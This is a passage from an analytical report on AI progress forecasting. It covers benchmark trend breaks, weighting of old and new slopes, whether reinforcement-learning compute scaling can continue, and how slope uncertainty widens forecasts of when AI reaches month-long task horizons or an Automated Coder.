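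WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. It also warns that the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too short a period to detect a break reliably. The result is therefore weak evidence of steady progress, but it does show that the speed-up is not visible on every benchmark.

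The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. These fields have checkable answers, which suit RLVR, and companies have openly targeted them. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have sped up less on work whose quality is harder to check. Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation, however, because a program also scores WeirdML V2. To apply the faster slope to another kind of work, a forecaster needs evidence that companies train for it or that training on something else carries over to it.

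The study also did not establish which curve is right. On each of the three measures, several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't give a precise growth rate. To see why, suppose an index rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for another two. A quadratic can stay within 1.2 points of this bent line for all four years. Epoch AI's interval for a single strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide, so data from a handful of models could not distinguish the two curves. Two years later, the quadratic is 19 points above the bent line. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the two forecasts would differ by almost four doublings.

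### Whose trend changed?

The trend across record-setting models can also steepen because a single company speeds up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that this happened in 2024. On this account, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and soon held most of the records, so the field's trend became OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year but showed a similar one in late 2025.

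Epoch AI's published scores support the part about 2024. OpenAI's best score rose by 4.5 points a year from March 2022 to May 2024, then by 15 points a year until December 2025. Anthropic's rose by about 11 points a year from July 2023 to June 2024, then by about 14 until November 2025. Anthropic's earlier rate is based on only three record-setting models, so a small change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

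METR found that Anthropic's progress on a capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). nostalgebraist argues that this speedup and the doubling of pace in 2024 don't amount to a fourfold speedup for the whole field, because each company sped up once, at a different time. Whatever the causes, a forecaster who applied both breaks in full to the whole field would overestimate how much it has sped up.

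It is also hard to tell a jump from a change of slope in the Anthropic data. METR argues against a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this fit the data quite well. A jump raises all later scores by the same amount, while a steeper slope adds more each year, so the difference grows the further ahead one forecasts. METR's newer trend rises by 29 points a year, and dprkay's rises by about 25 if the earlier slope is the same in both fits.

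dprkay also noticed that two unreleased models share dates with public ones and probably come from the same pretrained bases. They scored 1.6 to 1.7 points away from their public relatives, about three weeks of progress at the newer rate. Such pairs add little evidence about the slope.

A break that appears in only one kind of measurement, like the recent one in OpenAI's pretraining loss, deserves more caution. Techkoll reports that METR had reason to expect a matching break in the capability indices, because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. The faster fall in loss may well be real and lasting, but it does not yet justify a steeper forecast of capability.

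### How much weight should the new slope get?

A weighted average of the old slope and the new one can forecast better than either alone. The long record gives a fairly well-known slope that may be out of date, while the slope from the short record is current but has a large error.

Let μ_old be the old slope, μ̂ the estimate of the new one and μ the true slope now in force. The forecaster uses

$$\mu_w=w\,\hat\mu+(1-w)\,\mu_{\text{old}},$$

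so the error is

$$\mu_w-\mu=w\,(\hat\mu-\mu)+(1-w)\,(\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu).$$

The estimate μ̂ misses the true slope by a random error with standard deviation s. The old slope misses it by however much the trend has changed. Suppose that such changes average out to zero over many cases and have a standard deviation of d. If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error is

$$w^2s^2+(1-w)^2d^2 .$$

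Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives 2ws² = 2(1 − w)d², and therefore

$$w=\frac{d^2}{d^2+s^2}.$$

The new slope gets more weight when slopes often change a lot (a large d) and less when the new data are poor (a large s). If d and s are equal, the old and new slopes each get half the weight.

If the old doubling time is seven months and the new one is 4.3 months, METR's figure since 2023, the drifts are 1.19 and 1.93 a year. METR's interval for the new figure implies an s of 0.20 but leaves out permanent shocks. With a volatility of 0.8, those shocks add an error of 0.48 over two and three-quarter years, so the combined error is √(0.20² + 0.48²) = 0.52.

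The value of d is largely a guess. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer windows improved forecasts about as much as they would have if slopes had never changed, which suggests a small d. Epoch AI's estimates of the 2024 speed-up in AI, 40% for time horizons and 90% for its capability index, suggest a larger one, although people study such episodes because the change was large. A d of 0.5 a year is about 40% of the old slope. The table gives the weight on the new slope and the resulting doubling time for d values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 a year.

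| Typical change in slope (d) | s = 0.20, measurement error only | s = 0.52, with permanent shocks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 61%, 5.1 months | 19%, 6.3 months |
| 0.50 | 86%, 4.5 months | 48%, 5.4 months |
| 1.00 | 96%, 4.4 months | 79%, 4.7 months |

With d = 0.5 and permanent shocks, the calculation for the middle row is

$$w=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.27}=0.48,\qquad \mu_w=0.48\times1.93+0.52\times1.19=1.55 .$$

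Dividing ln 2 by the average slope of 1.55 per year gives a doubling time of 0.45 years, or 5.4 months. The calculation has to average the slopes, because averaging the doubling times would give 5.7 months.

Over two years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the time horizon by 11, one of 5.4 months by 22 and one of 4.3 months by 48. The weighted slope is still uncertain, with a standard error of

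$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2s^2}{d^2+s^2}}=0.36 .$$

Two standard errors either way allow doubling times from 3.7 to 10 months. That range comes from the slope alone, before adding future shocks.

The example is simplified in two ways. First, METR's seven-month figure covers the years since 2019, including the fast ones, so the two slopes share data and their errors are not independent. A slope from pre-2024 data alone would avoid this overlap, and Metavert's threefold yearly growth corresponds to a doubling time of 7.6 months. Second, the old slope has its own error. If it comes from five years with a volatility of 0.8, that error is 0.36, and adding its square to d² raises the weight on the new slope from 48% to 58%.

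The weight on the new slope should grow as the new trend gets longer. If permanent shocks cause most of the error, s² is K²/T, and the formula becomes

$$w=\frac{T}{T+K^2/d^2}.$$

With K = 0.8 and d = 0.5, K²/d² is about 2.6 years. The new slope should therefore get 28% of the weight after one year, half after 2.6 years and 80% only after ten. If the volatility K is really 0.2, the new slope should get half the weight after two months. The unknown volatility thus determines both whether the speed-up is statistically convincing and how quickly a forecaster should adopt it.

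Cotra's January 2026 forecast had the horizon growing from about five hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026. That implies doubling every 5.8 months, which puts roughly a third of the weight on the new slope. A weight of 48% would have given 27 hours, and the new slope alone 42. In May, METR added an estimate of about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. This is slightly above the range the suite can measure reliably. Restarting even the old seven-month trend from the model's release gives about 40 hours by the end of the year, so if that estimate is right, most of the forecast's shortfall came from a jump in level within a few months, which neither slope would have predicted.

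## Was the fast early progress of reinforcement learning a one-time catch-up?

A weighted average of the old and new slopes doesn't account for why the trend sped up, and the cause may have been temporary. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning (RL) compute tenfold in about four months, which it could do only because it had started from very little. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI warned that such growth would soon run up against the limit on total training compute. That November, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the gains RL could deliver with little compute were nearly over. But capabilities kept rising at about the same pace through June 2026, probably because better methods and stronger pretrained models made up for slower growth in RL compute.

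### How inputs set the pace

Suppose a capability score S rises with the logarithm of several kinds of compute. Its yearly gain is then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=s_{\text{RL}}\,g_{\text{RL}}+s_{\text{pre}}\,g_{\text{pre}}+s_{\text{inf}}\,g_{\text{inf}}+q .$$

Each g is the yearly growth of one kind of compute (RL, pretraining or inference), measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each s is the number of points gained per order of magnitude, and q is the yearly gain from better methods and data. The score follows a straight line over time only if every term is steady or the changes cancel out. Similarly, costs on an experience curve fall steadily only while production grows steadily.

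If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows by three orders of magnitude a year. If total training compute grows about fourfold a year, it grows by only 0.6 orders of magnitude. Once RL makes up most of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total, so gains proportional to the logarithm of RL compute would slow by a factor of about five (3/0.6).

The overall trend would slow by less. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have improved by about 15. If the older sources of progress still supply 6 of those 15 points, growth in RL compute accounts for at most 9. A fivefold slowdown in that growth would cut its contribution to about 2 points, so the index would rise by about 8 points a year, roughly half as fast as before.

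### When RL compute would reach the limit

OpenAI had not disclosed how much RL compute o1 took, so You's estimate used DeepSeek's R1, which had similar scores, as a stand-in. A colleague had estimated that R1's RL stage took about 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model. The largest training runs of the time exceeded 10²⁶ operations, about 2.2 orders of magnitude more than R1's RL stage. If RL compute grew by three orders of magnitude a year and the largest runs grew by 0.6, the gap would narrow by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year and close in about 11 months.

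Josh You expected RL compute to reach the limit by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months. By the same calculation, reaching the limit at those rates would take 8 to 15 months. The starting level matters little, because if it had been ten times lower, RL compute would have reached the limit only five months later.

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ operations for RL, under 1% of its pretraining compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 0.01%. These two figures are less useful because both models had first learned from the outputs of other reasoning models, so the figures may not show how much RL it takes to advance the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL and was working to raise that to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

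Josh You wrote only that progress "may slow down" after RL compute reached the limit. Companies could run out of suitable problems before then, or need so many experiments that the main training run would get less compute. But progress could stay fast if most of it had come from better data and algorithms.

### The slope in the o1 and o3 charts

Ord argues that scaling up RL compute improves performance less than scaling up inference compute by the same factor. When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts of the model's score on the AIME mathematics exam against RL compute and against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes covering a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude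 of compute. On this reading, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the RL compute.

A chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar slope. It covers three orders of magnitude of o1's training and one more of o3's, over which the score on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%.

Ord's slope for RL rests on four readings, two from each chart. The points in between are checkpoints from the same training, so they add little independent evidence. o1 appears in both charts, so the o3 chart is only partly a new test. All the data come from two models made by one company and tested on one kind of exam.

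Ord also compares o3 with GPT-5, which matched o3 on tests of software engineering and science using about a third as many tokens. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would explain this, but Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm the slope.

Small reading errors have a large effect because the slope ends up in an exponent. On the o1 chart, 33 points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per order. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes

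$$\frac{60}{16.5}=3.6\ \text{orders of magnitude},$$

or a factor of about 4,300. The o3 chart gives about 7,400. Fitting an S-shaped curve through the same readings gives 11,000 for the o1 chart and 4,500 for the o3 chart. If each reading from the o1 chart could be off by three points, the straight-line factor could be anywhere from 1,200 to 28,000. Ord's broader finding survives all these variations: on this exam, extra RL compute raised the score much less than extra inference compute did. But the figure of 10,000 is reliable only to within about a factor of ten.

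### What the next tenfold increase costs

A shallow slope hardly mattered while RL used little compute. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in RL compute changes the total.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the last tenfold increase |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
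| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord illustrates the step from o1 to o3 with an increase in RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute. OpenAI would have paid about a tenth more for training and gained as much as it would have by tripling the length of the model's reasoning, which would have tripled the cost of every answer. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5.

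A launch chart for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached this point. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more RL compute, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Ord also estimated how much more RL compute it would take for RL alone to match the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such step took about 100 times more pretraining compute, or two orders of magnitude. In earlier studies, one order of magnitude of training compute was equivalent to 1.5 orders of inference compute, and in Ord's charts, one order of inference compute is equivalent to two orders of RL compute. RL compute would therefore have to grow by 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million.

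*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, puts the first exchange rate at 1.4 instead of 1.5. The straight-line reading of the o1 chart puts the other at 1.8 instead of 2. These two small changes reduce the result from a million to about 110,000. That is still far beyond any foreseeable budget, so the conclusion holds as long as the slope stays the same.

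### Better recipes and stronger base models

The slope may change, however. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, cites a study of RL scaling in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method. The study used far less compute than o1 did, so the result may not hold at larger scales. If it did, RL compute would have to grow only about 100-fold, instead of 10,000-fold, for the same gain, and the fivefold slowdown in gains from RL would shrink to 2.5-fold.

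The same reply suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. Since then, companies have probably improved their training methods, and they have also put much of their effort into applying RL to new fields. The reply also objects that Ord used few data points and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes. But Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, so only the absolute amounts are missing.

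Ord's claim that most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning also needs qualifying, because models have improved at a fixed reasoning length too. Ord's measurements show that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score in December. After adjusting for the price per token, Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell to about a third in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

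Such savings may overstate progress, since small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. But extra inference compute can't fully replace better training. MIRI found that the gains from longer answers eventually level off, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given amount of inference compute.

Companies can also apply RL to a stronger pretrained model. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so training after pretraining drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. Consistent with this, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and o3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149.

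GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss and no reasoning training, scored 137, so better pretraining seems to have added about 10 points over GPT-4o. Ord's slope leaves out this source of progress because it describes what RL added while the base model stayed roughly the same.

### Longer tasks and the cost of inference

If progress depends on ever more inference compute, it could stall when AI becomes more expensive than human labour. In a separate article, Ord notes that rising costs are harmless if they grow no faster than the length of the tasks. If an agent handles tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, its cost relative to a person's stays the same. Ord worries that costs may be growing faster than task length.

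Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that people often miss this distinction. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an AI system does a one-hour task for $5. If it later does a two-hour task for $10, it uses twice the compute but still costs 5% as much as the person. Task length could double this way many times without making AI uncompetitive.

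The outlook is worse if each doubling of task length requires eight times as much inference compute, a rate that Greenblatt considers possible for easily checked tasks beyond the efficient range. The AI system would then cost $40 for the two-hour task, or 20% of the human cost. After two more doublings, it would cost more than three times as much as the person.

Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 consisted of newer models handling longer tasks at about the same fraction of human cost. But the cost curves in the article use invented data, so they only illustrate the argument. A reader suggests testing it by comparing the doubling time of inference costs with that of task time horizons.

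### RL compute in the models of 2026

Scoring the forecasts properly would require knowing how much RL compute each leading model used, and companies publish very little about it. In June 2025, a month before the Grok 4 chart appeared, SemiAnalysis described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. Composer 1.5 shows that RL compute can exceed pretraining compute, but it isn't evidence about the largest models.

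Anthropic has not disclosed what share of its training compute goes to RL, but it has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic later clarified that this limit includes RL. A commenter replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

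Given this limit, RL compute in most Claude models can't have kept growing at its early pace. If it had started at R1's level in January 2025 and grown tenfold every four months, it would have passed 10²⁶ operations that October and reached nearly 10²⁸, about a hundred times the limit, by June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, may have exceeded the limit, but probably not by that much. R1 is DeepSeek's model, and Anthropic's starting level could have been lower, but even a level ten times lower would have delayed these dates by only four months.

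You was therefore probably right that the rapid growth in RL compute could not last long.

### Did progress slow down on schedule?

The expected slowdown in capabilities did not appear in the first half of 2026. The table uses the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data.

| Period | Change in the best score | Points per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| September 2024 to August 2025 (o1-mini to GPT-5) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
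| August 2025 to June 2026 (GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5) | 155.1 to 162.5 | 15.0 |

The last row covers half of the period in the row above it. It matters most for You's forecast that RL compute would reach the limit around the start of 2026.

Six months is a short test, though. If growth had slowed to 8 points a year in December 2025, the best score in June would have been about 159. The actual score was 3.5 points higher. Epoch AI's intervals for GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference between their scores, if the errors are independent. The gap is only 1.5 standard errors, before allowing for any permanent shocks. If growth had returned to its old pace of 6 points a year, the gap would have been 1.9 standard errors.

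An earlier slowdown fits the data worse. If growth had fallen to 8 points a year after GPT-5, the best score in June would have been 156.7, below Fable 5's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by definition, so only the error in Fable 5's score matters, and 156.7 is about three standard errors below that score. This is good evidence against a sharp slowdown right after August 2025, but weaker evidence against one that began in 2026.

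Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in Epoch AI's data in June, and no model had beaten it by mid-August. That gap alone isn't enough to show that progress was slowing, because the record was still within the trend's 90% band. On 13 August the trend line stood at 164.5, with a band from 161.2 to 169.9. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 166. The trend line reaches 166 in late September, and the lower edge of the band reaches it in late December.

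Evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models supports the same conclusion. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, an internal model from November scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's own capability measure. METR also found that Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025, about when a slowdown in RL compute should have begun to show.

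It is too early to score Ord's forecast in the same way, because Ord set no date. A company that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining would need about 15 months to increase its RL compute tenfold and 34 months to increase it a hundredfold, if its total training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and all the growth goes into RL. At that pace, cheap scaling would be unlikely to end before 2027. But one of Ord's premises, that gains from scaling up pretraining had stalled, has already failed. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026.

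### Why the trend kept going

The slowdown may merely be late. Final runs use only a minority of research compute (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*), so companies can move compute from experiments to the final run and let RL outgrow the total for a while. If the final run takes a fifth of the research compute, moving everything into it would allow one fivefold increase. That equals about 14 months of growth at fourfold a year, and the company would have to give up all its experiments. A delay of several months is therefore plausible, but a delay of several years is not.

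Alternatively, Ord's slope, or You's assumption that compute was the main driver, may have been wrong from the start. A better recipe could have raised the gain per order of magnitude of compute, but it would have needed to raise it fivefold. If RL supplied 9 points a year while its compute grew by three orders of magnitude, each order added 3 points. To supply the same 9 points with growth of 0.6 orders, each order would have to add 15. The recipe comparison that Epoch AI cites shows a factor of only a little over two, so a steeper slope probably explains only part of the steady trend.

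Better data and algorithms could explain more of the fast early progress, because their contribution doesn't have to depend on the growth of RL compute. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in raw compute. Such algorithmic progress would also explain how Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could advance the frontier.

The remaining possibility is that other sources of progress, especially pretraining, sped up as RL compute slowed. To keep the trend straight, they would have had to add about 7 points a year at roughly the right time. That would be a large coincidence, though it is made less unlikely by companies moving researchers and compute to whatever currently gives the best returns. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems after the long run of models based on GPT-4o.

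The explanation that best fits the evidence is that RL compute grew more slowly, but recipes, data and pretraining improved enough to compensate. Alternatively, progress could have started slowing in early 2026, with noise still hiding the change. Another year of data would settle most of this, because the index would end up about 7 points lower if it rose by 8 points a year rather than 15.

The mix of inputs may also change for reasons other than technical limits. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of RL. In late November 2026, according to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself. If much of the progress that came from RL compute in 2025 now comes from pretraining, such decisions could slow the trend, however steep the slope in the o1 chart was.

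## What does this uncertainty do to forecasts of AI arrival dates?

Forecasters extend AI trends mostly to estimate a date, such as when models will complete tasks that take a person a month. The waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the slope of the trend. A slope lower than estimated therefore delays the date by more than a slope higher by the same amount would bring it forward, so the range of possible dates stretches much further on the late side. People also disagree about which level would count as arrival, and when the threshold is fairly close, this disagreement matters more than uncertainty about the slope.

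### From a slope to a date

Let x be the remaining distance in natural log units, meaning the logarithm of the threshold divided by the current level. On a straight trend, the waiting time is

$$T=\frac{x}{\mu}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 had a task time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, so x was ln(167/12) = 2.63, or 3.8 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 130.8 days since 2023, reaching a one-month horizon takes 16 months, until June 2027. At the seven-month doubling time of the longer record, it takes 27 months, until spring 2028.

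The faster figure corresponds to a drift of 1.93 a year. If the true drift is 50% higher, the wait shrinks from 16 months to 11. If it is 50% lower, the wait grows to 33 months. Overestimating the drift therefore changes the wait about three times as much as underestimating it by the same amount.

Future shocks add uncertainty even when the slope is known exactly. In a random walk with drift, the first time at which the series reaches the threshold has mean and variance

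$$E[T]=\frac{x}{\mu},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(T)=\frac{xK^2}{\mu^3}.$$

After x/μ years, the shocks have typically moved the level by K√(x/μ), and dividing this by the slope μ gives the standard deviation of the arrival time. With the volatility of 0.8 estimated from METR's series, this standard deviation is almost six months. The distribution is skewed towards late dates. Its most likely value is 14 months, its median 15 and its mean 16, and 80% of outcomes fall between 10 and 24 months.

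The forecaster also has to allow for an error in the slope, with standard error s. A small change in μ changes x/μ by −x/μ² times as much, so the approximate variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)\approx\frac{xK^2}{\mu^3}+\frac{x^2s^2}{\mu^4}.$$

This is Farmer and Lafond's formula for the level, divided by the square of the slope. With a slope error of 0.52, which covers permanent shocks and measurement error, the 80% band widens and runs from 9 to 29 months. The early edge moves by less than a month and the late edge by almost five months.

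If the slope error is normally distributed, the average arrival time is infinite, because the true slope might be zero or negative, in which case the series never reaches the threshold. Here the chance of that is only about one in 10,000. It is 3% for a two-year series with a slope error of 54% of the slope, the typical figure for other technologies. Forecasters should therefore give medians and percentiles for dates rather than averages.

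### One working month, or ten?

By November 2026, models were closer to completing tasks that take a person a working month. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months in METR's new data. Starting from 40 hours, a working month is 2.1 doublings away.

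The table gives waiting times from November 2026 for that threshold and for one ten times as high. It uses three doubling times: METR's figure since 2023, the weighted average of the old and new slopes, and the old figure of seven months. The volatility is 0.8 throughout, and the slope errors are 0.52 for the first row and 0.36 for the others. The percentiles don't include error in the starting level.

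| Doubling time | 167 hours, straight line | 167 hours, 10th / 50th / 90th percentile | 1,670 hours, straight line | 1,670 hours, 10th / 50th / 90th percentile |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.3 months | 9 months | 4 / 8 / 17 | 23 months | 14 / 22 / 39 |
| 5.4 months | 11 months | 5 / 10 / 21 | 29 months | 17 / 27 / 48 |
| 7 months | 14 months | 6 / 12 / 30 | 38 months | 20 / 35 / 70 |

With a threshold of one working month, switching from the fastest slope to the slowest delays the date from straight-line extrapolation by about five and a half months. Raising the threshold tenfold delays it by 14 months on the fastest slope and 23 months on the slowest. With these slopes, the choice of slope matters as much as a tenfold change in threshold only once the threshold is about 40 times the current level.

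A tenfold disagreement is realistic. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude shifts the forecast arrival date by 14 months even at the fast pace. Requiring higher reliability also makes the forecast date later. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists GPT-5's time horizon as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. That gap is almost two and a half doublings, which adds 11 months at the fast pace and 17 at the slow one.

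Errors in the current level shift the date in the same way. ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the fast pace. Time horizons estimated from the WeirdML benchmark in early 2026 doubled about every five months, similar to METR's, but were almost four times as long. A forecaster who relied on WeirdML would have expected each threshold about nine months earlier.

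Counting doublings also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian found that for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. This supports the assumption for tasks of a few hours, but it may not hold for much longer ones. In a March 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested that most month-long software projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably handle 80 hours of work could make continuous progress on projects of any size by dividing them up, and the last doublings needed to reach tasks of a working month or year would be much easier than the earlier ones.

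Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR avoids part of the problem by defining tasks so that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. But a definition that excludes whatever can be split leaves few natural tasks of a year or more, so it is unclear what the 1,670-hour threshold would measure.

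### When AI speeds up its own development

A straight line on a logarithmic scale leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. For this reason, one forecaster who extended METR's trends in August 2025 advised against extrapolating much beyond tasks that take a person a working month.

The simplest way to include such a speed-up is to make each doubling shorter than the last. If the first takes d months and each later one takes a fraction q less time, then n doublings take

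$$d\,\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}\ \text{months}.$$

Suppose d is 4.3 months and q is 10%. Going from 40 to 167 hours then takes 8.4 months, compared with 8.9 if q is zero, which hardly matters. Reaching 1,670 hours takes 19 months instead of 23. After 43 months, in mid-2030, the formula gives an infinite time horizon. If q is 20%, that happens in September 2028. A handful of noisy doublings is too little data to distinguish 10% from 20%, so a forecast of the distant future depends mainly on a number that the data barely constrain.

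A model's time horizon can be infinite under some definitions. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer for models and for METR's human testers. Once a model's success rate falls no faster than the humans' does, there may be no task length at which the humans pull ahead. The post considers it plausible that the horizon will become infinite within a finite time, but advises against extrapolating the noisy slope of the success curve by itself.

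### How the AI Futures model gets its dates

The best-known forecasts that build on METR's trend come from the AI Futures Project. The group became widely known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The group's later AI Futures model simulates how AI progress and the automation of research reinforce each other. One milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

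The December 2025 version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. One of its modellers used a median doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, and assumed that AI was speeding up software research by only about 10% at the time. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved that median to mid-2028. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time to four months and Lifland to four and a half, partly because METR's revised task suite showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon at 80% success from three years to one after being impressed by Opus 4.6, though no new measurement determines that threshold. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

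By August, the modellers themselves saw "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite value does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will bend upwards. The update therefore added estimates of how far away an Automated Coder is based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

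Their simple version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, so the wait is

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}=5\times4.25=21\ \text{months},$$

or until May 2028. The weakest input is the present level. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lower bound, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. With an uplift of 1.04, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030, and with 4 in September 2027. Using 32 instead of 20 for the threshold adds less than four months. Here the starting point is the larger problem, because a small uplift is close to zero once one has been subtracted, and its logarithm is then very sensitive to error.

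The slope is also uncertain. In the surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to three and a half months to correct for an unusually strong model at the end of the period. Any shared tendency among respondents to overestimate uplift would cancel out of the slope only if it stayed constant.

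All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. But rapid progress at the same few companies drives time horizons, reported uplift and revenue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. The modellers' final ranges, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, differ greatly.

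| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In the random-walk calculation, the 90th percentile is about twice as far away as the median. In Kokotajlo's forecast it is three times as far, in Halstead's ten times and in Lifland's 13 times. Shocks and slope errors of the size seen so far can't produce a tail reaching 2050 or 2070, so such a tail must come mostly from doubts about the threshold or about whether the trend will continue.

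### The November revision

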